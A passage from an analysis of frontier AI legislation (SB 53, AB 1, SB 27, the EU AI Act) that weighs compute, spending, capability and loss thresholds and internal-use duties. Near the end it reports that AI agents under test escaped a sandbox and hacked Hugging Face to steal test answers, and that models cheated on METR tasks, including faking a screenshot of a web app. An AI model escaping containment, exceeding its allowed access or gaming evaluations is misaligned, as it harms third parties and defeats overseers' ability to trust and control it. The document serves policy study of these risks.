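The estimates differ partly because some researchers measure the compute needed to reach a given loss, and others the compute needed to reach a given score on tests of ability. Loss reflects only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Test scores also reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's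 index of capabilities. Conversely, METR estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without an equivalent acceleration in their capabilities.

Estimates also depend on the size of the models researchers study. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods do little for small models and much more for large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. An experiment on small models could therefore greatly underestimate how much the same method would help a frontier developer.

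Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment of that kind. They trained small models, pairing the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, which makes g only about 1.9. But this is weak evidence that g is low at the frontier, because the models used a millionth of the compute in the European threshold, and the experiment left out reinforcement learning and any methods that companies keep secret.

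The top of the range comes from Aaron Scher, who estimated how quickly developers catch up with a capability others have already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a developer can train on the output of stronger models. The catch-up rate is also the relevant one for a law that aims to cover every dangerous model, whoever makes it.

A factor of 60 a year cannot have held for long, though. Over the roughly three years since the executive order, it would have cut the compute needed for a given capability more than 300,000-fold, so a single A100 could now do in less than two weeks what once took 10^26 FLOP. Nothing like that has happened. The figure may fit some comparisons over a few months, but 3 to 6 is a more reasonable assumption for a law that has to last several years. Even that range could prove too low, since it is based on past progress, and METR's assessment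 suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, the public had to guess how much compute Claude models used. Then Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and he attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress.

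On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. It also reports a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes training after pretraining. SB 53 likewise counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so most of these models seem to fall below it even when that training is included.

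"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers the statement consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. If they did, the threshold still covers the top tier but not the one just below it. Nesov also supposes, hypothetically, that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become three times as efficient. A developer could then build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold. If efficiency grows sixfold a year (g = 6), a capability that first takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^26 after about 7 months and 10^25 after about 23 months. If g is 3, these periods are 12 and 37 months.

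Outsiders have struggled to tell even which models a threshold covers. Brookings thought no current model met SB 53's threshold and that existing training runs were several orders of magnitude too small. CSIS counted three, based on public estimates. If those estimates are also too high for other companies' models, the true number could be even lower.

Heim and Koessler listed external verification as an advantage of compute, because the companies that rent out chips can see how much their customers use. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the American, European and British systems all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. A regulator that suspected a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have to ask its developer.

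### What SB 53 leaves out

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10^26 FLOP. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to the company's models above the compute threshold.

| Duty in SB 53 | Who must comply | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
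| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Their models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers; large ones must include their risk assessments | New or substantially modified models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Their models above 10^26 FLOP |
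| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Incidents that involve their models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous channel | Staff who report catastrophic dangers from the company's activities, or breaches of the law |

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and, a year later, uses better methods to train an equally capable one with 5 × 10^25. The developer must publish a report on the older model but not on the newer one. It must also tell the state's emergency office if the older model evades its controls in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, but it need not tell the state if the newer model does the same.

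Whistleblowers in this example keep their protection because the company became a frontier developer when it trained the older model. A company that had only trained models like the newer one would not be a frontier developer, so the law would not protect its staff. New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same figures, probably has a similar gap.

So far the gap has probably made little difference to what the public learns about Claude, since Anthropic publishes safety reports that the law does not require. It matters more for a developer that would rather not publish them. Brookings reports that some observers worry companies will deliberately keep their models just below 10^26. Kaplan's figures suggest that an efficient developer could stay below that threshold without trying, and with little loss of capability.

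### Ordinary models above the threshold

David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump picked in 2024 to advise the White House on AI, made the opposite complaint. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

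The objection is that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover companies that are not near the frontier. Suppose that 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million today and that the price of an operation falls by 30% a year. In three years, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $3.4 million, which many start-ups can afford. They would not need to be near the frontier, because it would have advanced by then.

Forecasts support a milder version of the complaint. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. By CSIS's count, about eighteen models were above 10^25 in May 2026 and about three were above 10^26, so the numbers would have to grow very quickly to match the forecast. The forecast for 10^26 now looks doubtful, because it assumed that training runs would keep getting larger, and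 Anthropic has advanced the frontier with smaller ones. Even 306 models would not bring most of Silicon Valley over the threshold, because several would come from the same company and most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models.

Kaplan's disclosure also partly answers Sacks's question. If some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many Claude models used considerably less, then a threshold of 10^25 is closer to the frontier than it looked in October.

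The disclosure also shows that developers differ in how efficiently they use compute, a problem that no choice of threshold would solve. Suppose one developer's methods are a year ahead of a rival's and g is 6. The leader's model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then be as capable as the rival's at 1.2 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would cover the rival's model and miss the leader's. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the leader's model would also cover weaker models from less efficient developers. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute, a measure that adjusts for better methods, tracks risk more closely, but they consider it much harder to measure. A developer would also have to reveal its methods before anyone could check the adjustment.

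A law could also define its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would spare ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But it would miss more dangerous models than a fixed threshold, because the cutoff would rise with the largest training runs just as dangerous capabilities became possible with less compute.

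### An argument from 2024

In 2024 Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned whether training compute is a good stand-in for risk and warned that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some relevant problems but had misjudged what a threshold is for. They argued that it should be a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, and that the results of that inspection should generally determine what a developer must do to make a model safe. They accepted that better methods would weaken the link between compute and risk, but thought this might happen gradually and that regulators should update the threshold as it did.

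Hooker's warning has held up well for the 10^26 threshold. Just over three years after the executive order, a leading developer reported that most of its new models were below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler expected regulators to update the threshold, but this has mostly not happened. Their advice on how to count compute has also aged. They wanted to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so leaving it out of the count would miss even more models.

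Their idea of using the threshold as a first filter has held up better. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer has to notify a regulator and run some tests, and can then carry on, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody outside the company may ever examine it. Legislators can therefore reasonably set the threshold low and accept some false alarms when crossing it brings only light duties. If it brings heavy duties, such as a limit on research, each false alarm does much more harm, and Sacks's objection becomes stronger.

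### Lowering the threshold and adding a spending test

California's AB 1 and Anthropic's draft both respond by lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, a group of European researchers, instead propose raising the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Both changes may be justified, since the European threshold brings duties to evaluate models and reduce risks, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

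If g is 6, a tenfold cut in the threshold lasts only 15 months. If the legislature passes AB 1 in 2027 and it takes effect on the usual date, 1 January 2028, almost 13 months will have passed since Bauer-Kahan introduced it, so most of the gain will be gone when the law takes effect. The new threshold would cover roughly the capabilities that a threshold of 7 × 10^25 would cover today. If g is 3, the equivalent is about 3 × 10^25, which is still a considerable improvement on SB 53.

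The legislature could instead write the formula into the law, so that the threshold fell automatically every year, but it would have to choose a value for g. If it chose 3 and the true value was 6, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If it chose 60, the threshold would soon be low enough to cover student projects.

AB 1 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so a start-up that could afford only a single $10 million training run would not face them. This is a fairly good answer to Sacks, because the lower threshold covers more of the models that large developers make, while the spending test keeps most of the burden off other developers.

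A spending test does not extend the law to dangerous models below the compute threshold. When a law applies only to developers that meet both tests, the spending test can only exempt developers that the compute test alone would have covered. To cover an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the law would have to apply to developers that meet either test, or drop the compute test for companies that spend enough.

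SB 27's compute cap and deployment lag both exempt models below 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues list this exemption as one of their two main concerns. A developer could do its research with small models that neither limit covers. Lifland and colleagues think methods probably improve fast enough for a newly trained small model to beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would still allow.

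Whether they are right depends on g and on how large the older models are. If g is 6, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP about 15 months earlier, so a lag of a few months would still matter. But it would match one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP only about 7 months earlier. Many Claude models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, so the shorter period may be more realistic for much of Anthropic's range, though not for its largest models.

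Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. The bill's spending test would also need to be removed or revised, because it counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP toward the $1 billion that brings a developer under the limits. A company that moved enough of its research to smaller models could drop below that amount, and the cap would no longer apply to it.

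## Risks that arise outside training, and other tests of coverage

A compute threshold assumes that training determines what a model can do, and a duty that begins at release assumes that the model does little harm before the public can use it. If either assumption stops being true, a law can cover the right companies but regulate the wrong stage of development. The European Union has already had to rewrite its AI Act for a similar reason.

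### How the EU rewrote the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. Most other systems faced light duties or none. A company that trained a general-purpose model and let its customers choose how to use it had no clear place in this scheme.

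The member states began to fill the gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mainly by extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted for duties on the companies that train the underlying models, regardless of how their customers use them. France, Germany and Italy argued that autumn for codes of conduct instead, and in December the negotiators settled on two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. The duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission.

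This history partly supports opponents of early legislation. If the EU had adopted the Commission's text in 2022, it would have had a large new AI law with no duties for the developer of the model behind ChatGPT. But legislators added such duties before the final vote and kept most of the original rules. For example, a tool that screens job applicants is still a high-risk use when it runs on a general-purpose model. The legislators were also lucky, because if they had finished six months before ChatGPT's release instead of a year after it, they would have needed a second law to make the same changes.

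The repair relied on a new prediction that training compute would remain a good sign of a model's power. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which do better on hard problems by computing for longer before they answer.

### Capability from running a model longer

Within months, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, was warning that frontier laws around the world largely assumed that more pretraining was the way to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, put rough numbers on the problem. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and offers a rule of thumb:

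effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is at a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. If its developer runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The 0.7 comes from earlier research, which estimated that each extra order of magnitude of inference compute is equivalent to between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pretraining compute. At 0.5, the model would only match one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

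The rule works only while extra inference keeps helping. Many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more computation doesn't help, and researchers need substantial time to raise that plateau. Ord doubts that anyone could have made good use of 100,000 times the normal inference compute on a GPT-4-level model. But the plateaus were already rising quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Ord thought the company's deep research tool, built on o3, might well outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP while staying below that threshold.

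Extra inference also helps much more with some tasks than with others. It helps most with long tasks and tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Unfortunately, these include finding software vulnerabilities and improving AI training code.

Cost is a stronger limit, because a developer that needs 100 times the inference compute for each task can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. A thief who stole the model would also have to pay for that compute. A model whose abilities depend on heavy inference compute is therefore less likely to spread quickly, though its owner can still use it on a few problems that justify the cost.

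Ord wrote when progress in pretraining seemed to have stalled at about the level of GPT-4, but it has since picked up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before. Training therefore still matters a great deal, and leaving it out of a law would be no better than leaving out inference.

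So far legislators have ignored inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory code, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. The comparison leaves out California and New York, but California's SB 53 also counts only the compute used to train and later modify a model.

Adding inference to the total would be difficult because, as Ord points out, a training threshold identifies dangerous models, whereas the amount of inference depends on how someone uses them. The same model might fall below the threshold when it answers a customer's question and above it when it works for a weekend on a mathematical proof. As a compromise, Ord suggests that a law keep its main threshold of 10^26 FLOP and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose training prepares them to benefit from a lot of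 inference. That distinction was useful in early 2025, but most leading models now get such training, so the lower threshold would in practice become the only one, and it would cover a great many models.

### Capability from reinforcement learning

Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning to teach them to use long computation, so the effects of reinforcement learning and inference are hard to separate, but together they are large. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

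Reinforcement learning is less of a problem for SB 53 than inference is, because the law counts the operations a developer uses for it. A law that counted only pretraining would miss the abilities a model gains this way. But SB 53 counts these operations the same as pretraining operations, and 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on well-chosen tasks may increase a model's dangerous abilities far more than the same number used for pretraining on more text.

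### Models that never leave the company

A new model often spends weeks or months inside the company before release, while staff test it, write code with it and use it for research. Legal duties triggered by release do little about dangers that begin in-house, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, though release was a sensible trigger when the main worry was a customer asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent.

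The gap matters most when a model helps to build its successor. Ord describes one way this could happen, using AlphaGo Zero, the program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go:

1. The developers start with a model that suggests promising moves at a glance.
2. Two copies play 25,000 games against each other. Each consults the model thousands of times to search ahead, which makes its play much stronger but much slower.
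3. The developers train the model to predict, at a glance, the moves that the slow search chose.
4. They repeat the process with the improved model.

If something similar works for AI research, a developer could use an expensive in-house model to produce a cheaper and stronger one, then use that one to produce another. Research may prove much harder to improve this way than Go, which has clear rules and a clear winner. But if it does work, a law whose requirements begin at release would apply only to whichever generation the company decided to sell.

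European law is unclear on this point. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who concludes that the AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. But the duties on general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model used only to design training experiments fits this exemption, but a regulator could reply that the experiments lead to a product.

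SB 53 does better because it requires a large developer's safety framework to deal with risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. The developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. But the law does not require the developer to finish the assessment before staff start using the model, and three months is a long time if research is speeding up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats recursive self-improvement as a challenge that California still has to meet.

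### Picking out companies by spending or revenue

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that the law instead regulate how large frontier AI companies behave. It could identify these companies by, for example, their yearly spending on AI research and development. A company would have the same duties whether its next model was large or small, and whether or not it released the model. The duties could also cover matters that don't belong to any single model, such as guarding research secrets or supervising the AI agents that work on the company's own code.

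Spending is fairly easy to audit, but a law must specify which spending counts. A law that counted all AI research would cover makers of driverless cars and perhaps some banks. Limiting the count to frontier research would require defining a frontier model, which would bring back the compute threshold. SB 27, for example, counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP towards its $1 billion test.

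A spending test also misses companies that catch up with the leaders at low cost. A company that trains on the output of stronger models may reach a dangerous capability a year later for a small fraction of the leaders' budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is therefore best suited to risks that appear first at the frontier, such as recursive self-improvement. It is less suited to a danger like help with biological weapons, which is just as serious when it comes from a small company's model.

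For internal use, revenue is a much worse test of coverage than spending. A laboratory that is funded by investors and uses its models only for research may have no revenue, so it could train the largest model in the world without becoming a large frontier developer under SB 53. It would then be exempt from the duty to report on internal use, which applies only to large frontier developers, even though it uses all its models internally. AB 1 would largely close this gap by replacing the revenue test with a spending test.

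### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead apply to any model that reaches a set score on a general capability index or can perform a specific dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. This kind of test comes closest to what legislators care about. Better methods, reinforcement learning and extra inference all raise the score, so a developer cannot use one of them to gain capability unnoticed.

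The main difficulty with a capability test is that a developer has to run it before knowing whether the law applies. A broader rule is still needed to determine who has to test, and legislators would probably base it on compute or spending. A capability test is therefore more useful for deciding what a developer must do than for identifying which developers the law covers.

Scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from March 2025, at 144.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3. A legal threshold of 145 would fall in the middle of that interval, and a company facing expensive duties would have a strong incentive to dispute whether its model had crossed it. The score also depends on how much compute the model can use during the test. A developer could test a model with little compute, stay below the threshold, and then give its own researchers a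 thousand times as much inference compute. To prevent this, the law would have to require tests with at least as much compute as the company uses in practice.

The AI Act already contains a loose version of this approach. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP after weighing several criteria, including its benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can therefore cover an unusually efficient model if it learns the model exists. User numbers would not help it find a model that the developer keeps in-house.

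### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies somewhere between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. The measure, which he also calls log-perplexity, is

loss = −(1/N) × (log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN)

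where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text that the model has not seen, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 41% on a typical occasion, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50%.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He proposes these limits as commitments between companies, but a legislature could also use loss as a test of coverage, by applying the law to every model with a loss below a set level.

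Such a test would have an advantage over a compute threshold. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, a loss threshold still covers the same models, while a compute threshold covers fewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss to compute for this reason but doubts that loss is exactly the right measure.

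Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered Pachocki in the same post in which he disclosed how little compute most Claude models had used. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three reservations about using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not register reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's index of capabilities:

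| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's indices seem to use about the same scale, since o1 scores close to 142.6 on both. If so, 22 points equal about a year and a half of frontier progress at the recent pace. A law that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, the more capable of the two.

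His other reservations concern how developers would respond to a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), explains that a developer could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be wrong at every Z in ordinary text, so its predictions would score badly and it would seem safely above the limit. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faults in some of its thousands of practice environments helped to cause recent incidents.

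Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −90 for each. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other divides it into 130, its loss is 0.69, and it appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Regulators could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also need every developer to use the same text, whereas OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code.

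Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparison and progress outside pretraining. The more models can improve at a fixed loss, the more serious the second problem is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this improvement for reasoning models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At a fixed loss, their capability rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap made reinforcement learning and inference the only ways left to improve.

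Halving the speed could still be very valuable in a voluntary slowdown, and Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit as one measure among several, though they prefer others. Loss is hard to recommend for deciding whom a law covers, because a legislature would be replacing compute, which developers can at least count in a standard way, with a measure that developers can easily manipulate and by which o3 ranked below GPT-4.5.

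Kaplan suggests tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the only measure discussed here that directly concerns what happens inside a company before release.

### Duties that begin with internal use

The SAFE AI draft, AB 1 and SB 27 would all regulate internal use. The SAFE AI draft would have government evaluators test models before internal use, while AB 1 would leave that assessment to the developer. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. The state's emergency office could issue orders to contain an incident.

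"Before internal use" is harder to define than "before release". A company releases a model on a particular day, but it may begin using one gradually, with a few engineers trying out an unfinished version while training continues. It also has to run a model to assess it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were already in testing, so a duty to assess models before internal use might have applied too late to stop them. To prevent a repeat, the law would also have to require secure conditions for the tests. AB 1's 24-hour reporting duty would at least ensure that the state heard about such an attack quickly. If lives were at imminent risk, the developer would have only one hour to alert an authority, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

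SB 27 reverses the usual order, since its deployment lag would delay a company's use of a new model in its own research but not the model's release to customers. This makes sense if the main danger is a rapid cycle of models building better models. But Lifland and colleagues describe a loophole. A start-up could buy access to the new model on the first day and use it for AI research, and the results might reach the developer. They also consider the definition of the lag somewhat vague, which could make it hard to enforce.

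The bill's reporting duty may be more durable than its limits. The monthly reports that White describes would cover the division of compute, the models' capabilities, and surveys of how much AI speeds up employees' work. Staff surveys are weak evidence of the actual speedup, but regular surveys would show changes. Legislators would also no longer have to wait for a company to invite METR in.

Any duty on internal use is hard to check from outside. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, and found that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates. A cloud provider or another business often stands between the developer and public users and can keep records, but there may be no such intermediary when a developer runs its own model on its own chips. That is a strong argument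 for placing evaluators inside the company, as AB 1 and the SAFE AI draft would do, and for protecting whistleblowers.

### One model under every test

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses reinforcement learning to prepare it for very long computation. It then runs the model with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Only the company's researchers use the model, and they use it to design the next one. If performance does not plateau, the model would be as capable under Ord's rule as one trained with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 5 × 10^26 on the more cautious estimate.

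The owner might be a new laboratory that has trained no larger model, sells nothing, and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, mostly on running this model. Or it might be an established developer with large revenues and several models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Test | New laboratory | Established developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: model above 10^26 FLOP | Misses the company and the model | Covers the company, but most duties miss this model |
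| AI Act: model above 10^25 FLOP, or designated, and on the market | Misses the model | Misses the model |
| Revenue above $500 million, with no compute test | Misses the company | Covers the company |
| Spending above $1 billion on all AI research | Covers the company | Covers the company |
| Tested capability | Covers the model if someone tests it with enough inference compute | Same |
| Pretraining loss | Probably misses the model | Probably misses the model |
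| SAFE AI draft: tests before internal deployment | Covers the model only if it meets the definition of a frontier model | Same |
| AB 1: assessment before internal use, above 10^25 FLOP | Misses the model | Misses the model, though evaluators in the building might notice it |
| SB 27: cap and lag, above 10^25 FLOP | Misses the company and the model | Misses the model, though monthly reports might show a jump in research speed |

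AB 1 and SB 27 do worse on coverage than their purpose would suggest. Both would regulate internal use, which addresses the stage problem, but both use training compute to decide which models are covered. The spending test does well because it can cover a model that is expensive to run even if it cost little to train.

Few companies would have a reason to build exactly this model today. If 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million, the model cost $5 million to train, while an equally capable one that relied on training alone would cost about $3 billion. For a handful of very valuable questions, the smaller model is cheaper overall, even with expensive inference. For everyday research by thousands of agents, inference would soon cost more than the company had saved on training, and it would be better off training a larger model, which AB 1 and SB 27 would cover. But a company near a legal threshold has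 an extra reason to stay below it, and better methods keep reducing how much inference a small model needs.

Legislators could cover the model by applying duties to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research of any kind, and by requiring them to test each new model before it does research. The tests would have to use as much computation as the companies' researchers will use. Legislators would have to exempt makers of driverless cars separately, perhaps by limiting the duties to general-purpose models. They would still need a compute or capability test to cover companies that spend less, since a company that copied the model two years later might never reach the spending threshold.

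## Whether safety requirements written now will prove wrong

A law that covers the right companies at the right stage still has to tell them what to do. Many opponents of frontier laws think it is too early to write that part. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows which safety practices prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models.
2. A statute that requires particular practices makes today's guesses compulsory.
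3. A compulsory guess that turns out wrong wastes effort, or reassures the public about a model that is in fact dangerous.
4. Legislators should therefore wait until researchers and standards bodies have worked out what to require.

The first step is largely true, as the attack on Hugging Face illustrates. It began with a common safety practice, testing models for dangerous abilities. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how OpenAI measured its agents' hacking ability by turning off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confining the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. A statute that required every developer to test hacking ability with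 the safeguards off, but didn't mention containment, would have required the step that led to the attack.

Test results can mislead too. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report from a few months earlier, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version.

The argument is much weaker against other duties, which depend far less on unsettled research. On almost any theory of AI risk, a developer should secure its test environment and tell someone in government when agents escape from it.

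### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In their Carnegie report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues call much the same problem an "evidence dilemma", because a premature response may entrench ineffective policies, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious risks.

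Opponents of early legislation rely on the first half of the dilemma and supporters on the second, but neither half is decisive alone. A mistaken law can become entrenched as companies hire compliance staff and auditors build businesses around it, and the absence of a law can become entrenched as companies build their products and research around having no limits. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. By that standard, a duty to publish safety plans is a fairly safe early step because a legislature can repeal it without much disruption, while a licensing system with its own agency is riskier. But some effects of doing nothing are permanent, since no later law can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

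Waiting helps only if legislators learn something in the meantime. Companies hold much of the evidence about which practices work, and without a law they decide how much of it to share.

### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047 is the best test of the argument, because many critics used it against the bill and more than two years have passed since. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Besides the largest and most expensive models, the final version covered versions of them that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A developer would have had to:

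- secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and make a full shutdown possible, all before training began
- assess whether the model could cause or enable a catastrophe before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and testing
- take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of such a catastrophe
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours

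Few of these duties prescribed a method. Developers would have written their own protocols and chosen their own tests, considering federal guidance and industry practice without being bound by them. Earlier drafts were more rigid, and much of the best-known criticism is about those drafts.

### What the critics said

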